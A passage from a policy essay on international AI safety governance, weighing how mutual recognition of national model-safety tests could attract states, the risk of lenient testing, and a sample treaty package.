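Google signed the European code, which helps it comply with a binding law, but not the Paris Call, which offers no such help. This is consistent with market access influencing companies. But three texts and six companies are too few to be sure, and companies may also have considered their relations with the American government. *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reports that Meta accepted a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content, which suggests that it objects to particular terms rather than to every European code.

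The American pact could make it harder to recruit companies and governments to a stricter agreement. It lets companies police themselves, as Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) points out, and companies that sign it can claim they are already committed to safety. But if audits under the pact used methods that met a published standard, members of a model-safety agreement could accept the results even while the United States stayed outside it.

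### The safety institutes and the Council of Europe convention

The Paris Call gives existing networks a role in making test results comparable, and names the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Nine countries and the European Union founded that network in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. The founders included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya, but not China. China had no official national institute at the time, although several Chinese organisations did similar work.

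The American and British AI safety institutes have shown that they can work together by jointly testing OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Joint testing helps a small institute learn from a larger one, but it does not oblige either government to accept the other's results. Scholefield and colleagues expect an international agreement to need that obligation, because institutes may get deep access only to models developed in their own countries.

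The Council of Europe's AI convention is legally binding, unlike the network, but ratifying it gives states no special access to markets or test results. In October 2026 it had only one of the five ratifications it needs to take effect, and none of the three that must come from Council members. The one ratification was from the European Union on behalf of its 27 member states, so those three will probably have to come from the Council's other 19 members. Drafters who expect a group of states to join together could avoid this problem by counting each of the group's members towards the threshold.

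The two-year delay suggests that a low ratification threshold achieves little when states have no pressing reason to ratify. It does not prove that the convention has failed, since two years is not unusually long for a treaty to gather ratifications.

### How one recognised test could attract states

Mutual recognition, in which each member accepts the others' safety tests, could give countries a reason to join. Suppose eight countries each require a separate test that costs a developer $2 million per release. A developer that sells in all eight pays $16 million per release. If all eight accept one test, the developer pays $2 million and saves $14 million.

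A developer based in a member country saves more as more countries join. With k members, it needs one test for all the members and one for each of the other 8 − k countries, so it saves 2(k − 1) million dollars.

| Members | Tests needed | Cost per release | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | $16 million | $0 |
| 2 | 7 | $14 million | $2 million |
| 4 | 5 | $10 million | $6 million |
| 6 | 3 | $6 million | $10 million |
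| 8 | 1 | $2 million | $14 million |

A developer based in a non-member country still needs all eight tests. If its government joins, the developer saves $2 million per release for each existing member. Developers in the existing member countries also save another $2 million each per release, so members have a reason to welcome newcomers.

Suppose running a test institute costs a government $10 million a year. If the country's developers release one model a year, joining breaks even once there are five members. If they release three, joining saves more than it costs with only two members, because the developers save $12 million. A country with no developers saves nothing, however many members there are. So the first members would probably be countries whose developers release many models, and the others would need a different incentive.

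Part of the saving could pay for that incentive. If each of the eight countries has one developer that releases one model a year, the developers together save $112 million. A fee of $2 million per release would raise $16 million a year for states without developers and still leave each developer $12 million better off.

These savings depend on several states requiring tests. Much government testing is still voluntary. American developers, for example, submit models for government review by agreement, and in June 2026 the White House was still urging Meta to take part (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Recognition becomes a strong incentive only after separate national tests have become a burden. That may be a reason to agree on it early, before each country has built a system it wants to defend.

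### Why recognition can lower standards

If every member accepts every other member's test, a developer will prefer the easiest one. Suppose one of the eight countries loosens its test and attracts foreign developers whose fees and investment are worth $3 million a year to it. The weaker test allows more dangerous models onto the market and causes an expected $16 million of harm a year, spread equally over the eight countries. The lenient country bears $2 million of this, so it gains $1 million a year, while the other seven together lose $14 million.

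Without mutual recognition, foreign developers would gain little by moving to the lenient country, since they would still have to pass seven other tests. The country would bear the extra risk at home and attract little new business. Recognition therefore creates the temptation to be lenient, and the temptation grows with membership because a pass opens more markets.

Members could require each developer to use the institute in its home country. This would prevent developers from choosing the institute with the easiest test, but a government may favour its own companies. Aviation regulators around the world largely relied on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX until two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. European regulators then did their own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

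Repeating some tests would be a cheaper safeguard than repeating them all. If a second institute, chosen at random, repeated one test in five, the developer would pay an average of $0.4 million more per release. It would still save $13.6 million once all eight countries had joined. Members could stop recognising an institute whose results repeatedly proved too lenient.

Even a test run honestly can miss a danger. The British institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Recognition should therefore mean only that a developer has completed an agreed test, and each member should keep the right to suspend a model when new evidence of danger appears. The member should have to publish its reasons and submit them to review within a few weeks. Otherwise, it could use suspensions to protect its own companies.

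### A sample package

The example terms below are for an agreement on testing and incident reporting. They do not limit how powerful a model may become, so the agreement could start without the United States or China. An agreement that could force developers to pause would need both countries.

| Element | Terms |
|---|---|
| Start | Recognition begins when four states with working test institutes have ratified |
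| Offer | Developers in member states need one test for all members' markets, and member governments receive confidential incident reports and early use of new models for cyber defence |
| Penalty | Once members account for half of world spending on AI services, they ban the direct sale of untested advanced models |
| Early reward | The first four institutes draft the initial test methods, but their special role ends after three years |
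| Test methods | Members publish the methods, revise them every two years and give every qualified member institute the same confidential test questions |
| Entry criteria | A state joins 90 days after an independent panel confirms that it can require tests, report serious incidents and protect confidential information |
| Check on standards | A second institute repeats one test in five, and members can suspend recognition of a lenient institute |
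| Help for poorer states | A fee on each release pays for training and access to AI models, and states may share a regional institute |

Developers from non-member countries could still sell in members' markets if they passed each market's own test. The ban would apply to untested models from every country, including members, which should make it easier to defend under WTO law than a ban based on membership. Outsiders would still have a reason to join, because their developers would face more tests than members' developers.

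The two starting conditions let the safer part of the agreement take effect before the riskier part. Four states can recognise one another's tests without provoking anyone, but a sales ban by four small markets would achieve little and might bring retaliation. By the time members make up half the market, they should have written the rules into national law and gained some experience applying them, which would put them in a stronger position if the United States or China objected.

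The early reward carries some risk of lock-in, since the first methods will suit the developers that the founding institutes know best. The revisions every two years give later members a chance to change those methods. A majority that includes members outside the founding four should be enough to make a change, and no founder should have a veto.

Publishing the test methods lets a government prepare before it applies and lets its developers see what the tests will require. The exact questions must stay confidential because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. But if the founders kept the questions to themselves, later members could not run the recognised test and would have to send their developers to a founder's institute. The agreement should therefore give new members the questions on the day they join, under the same security conditions as the founders.
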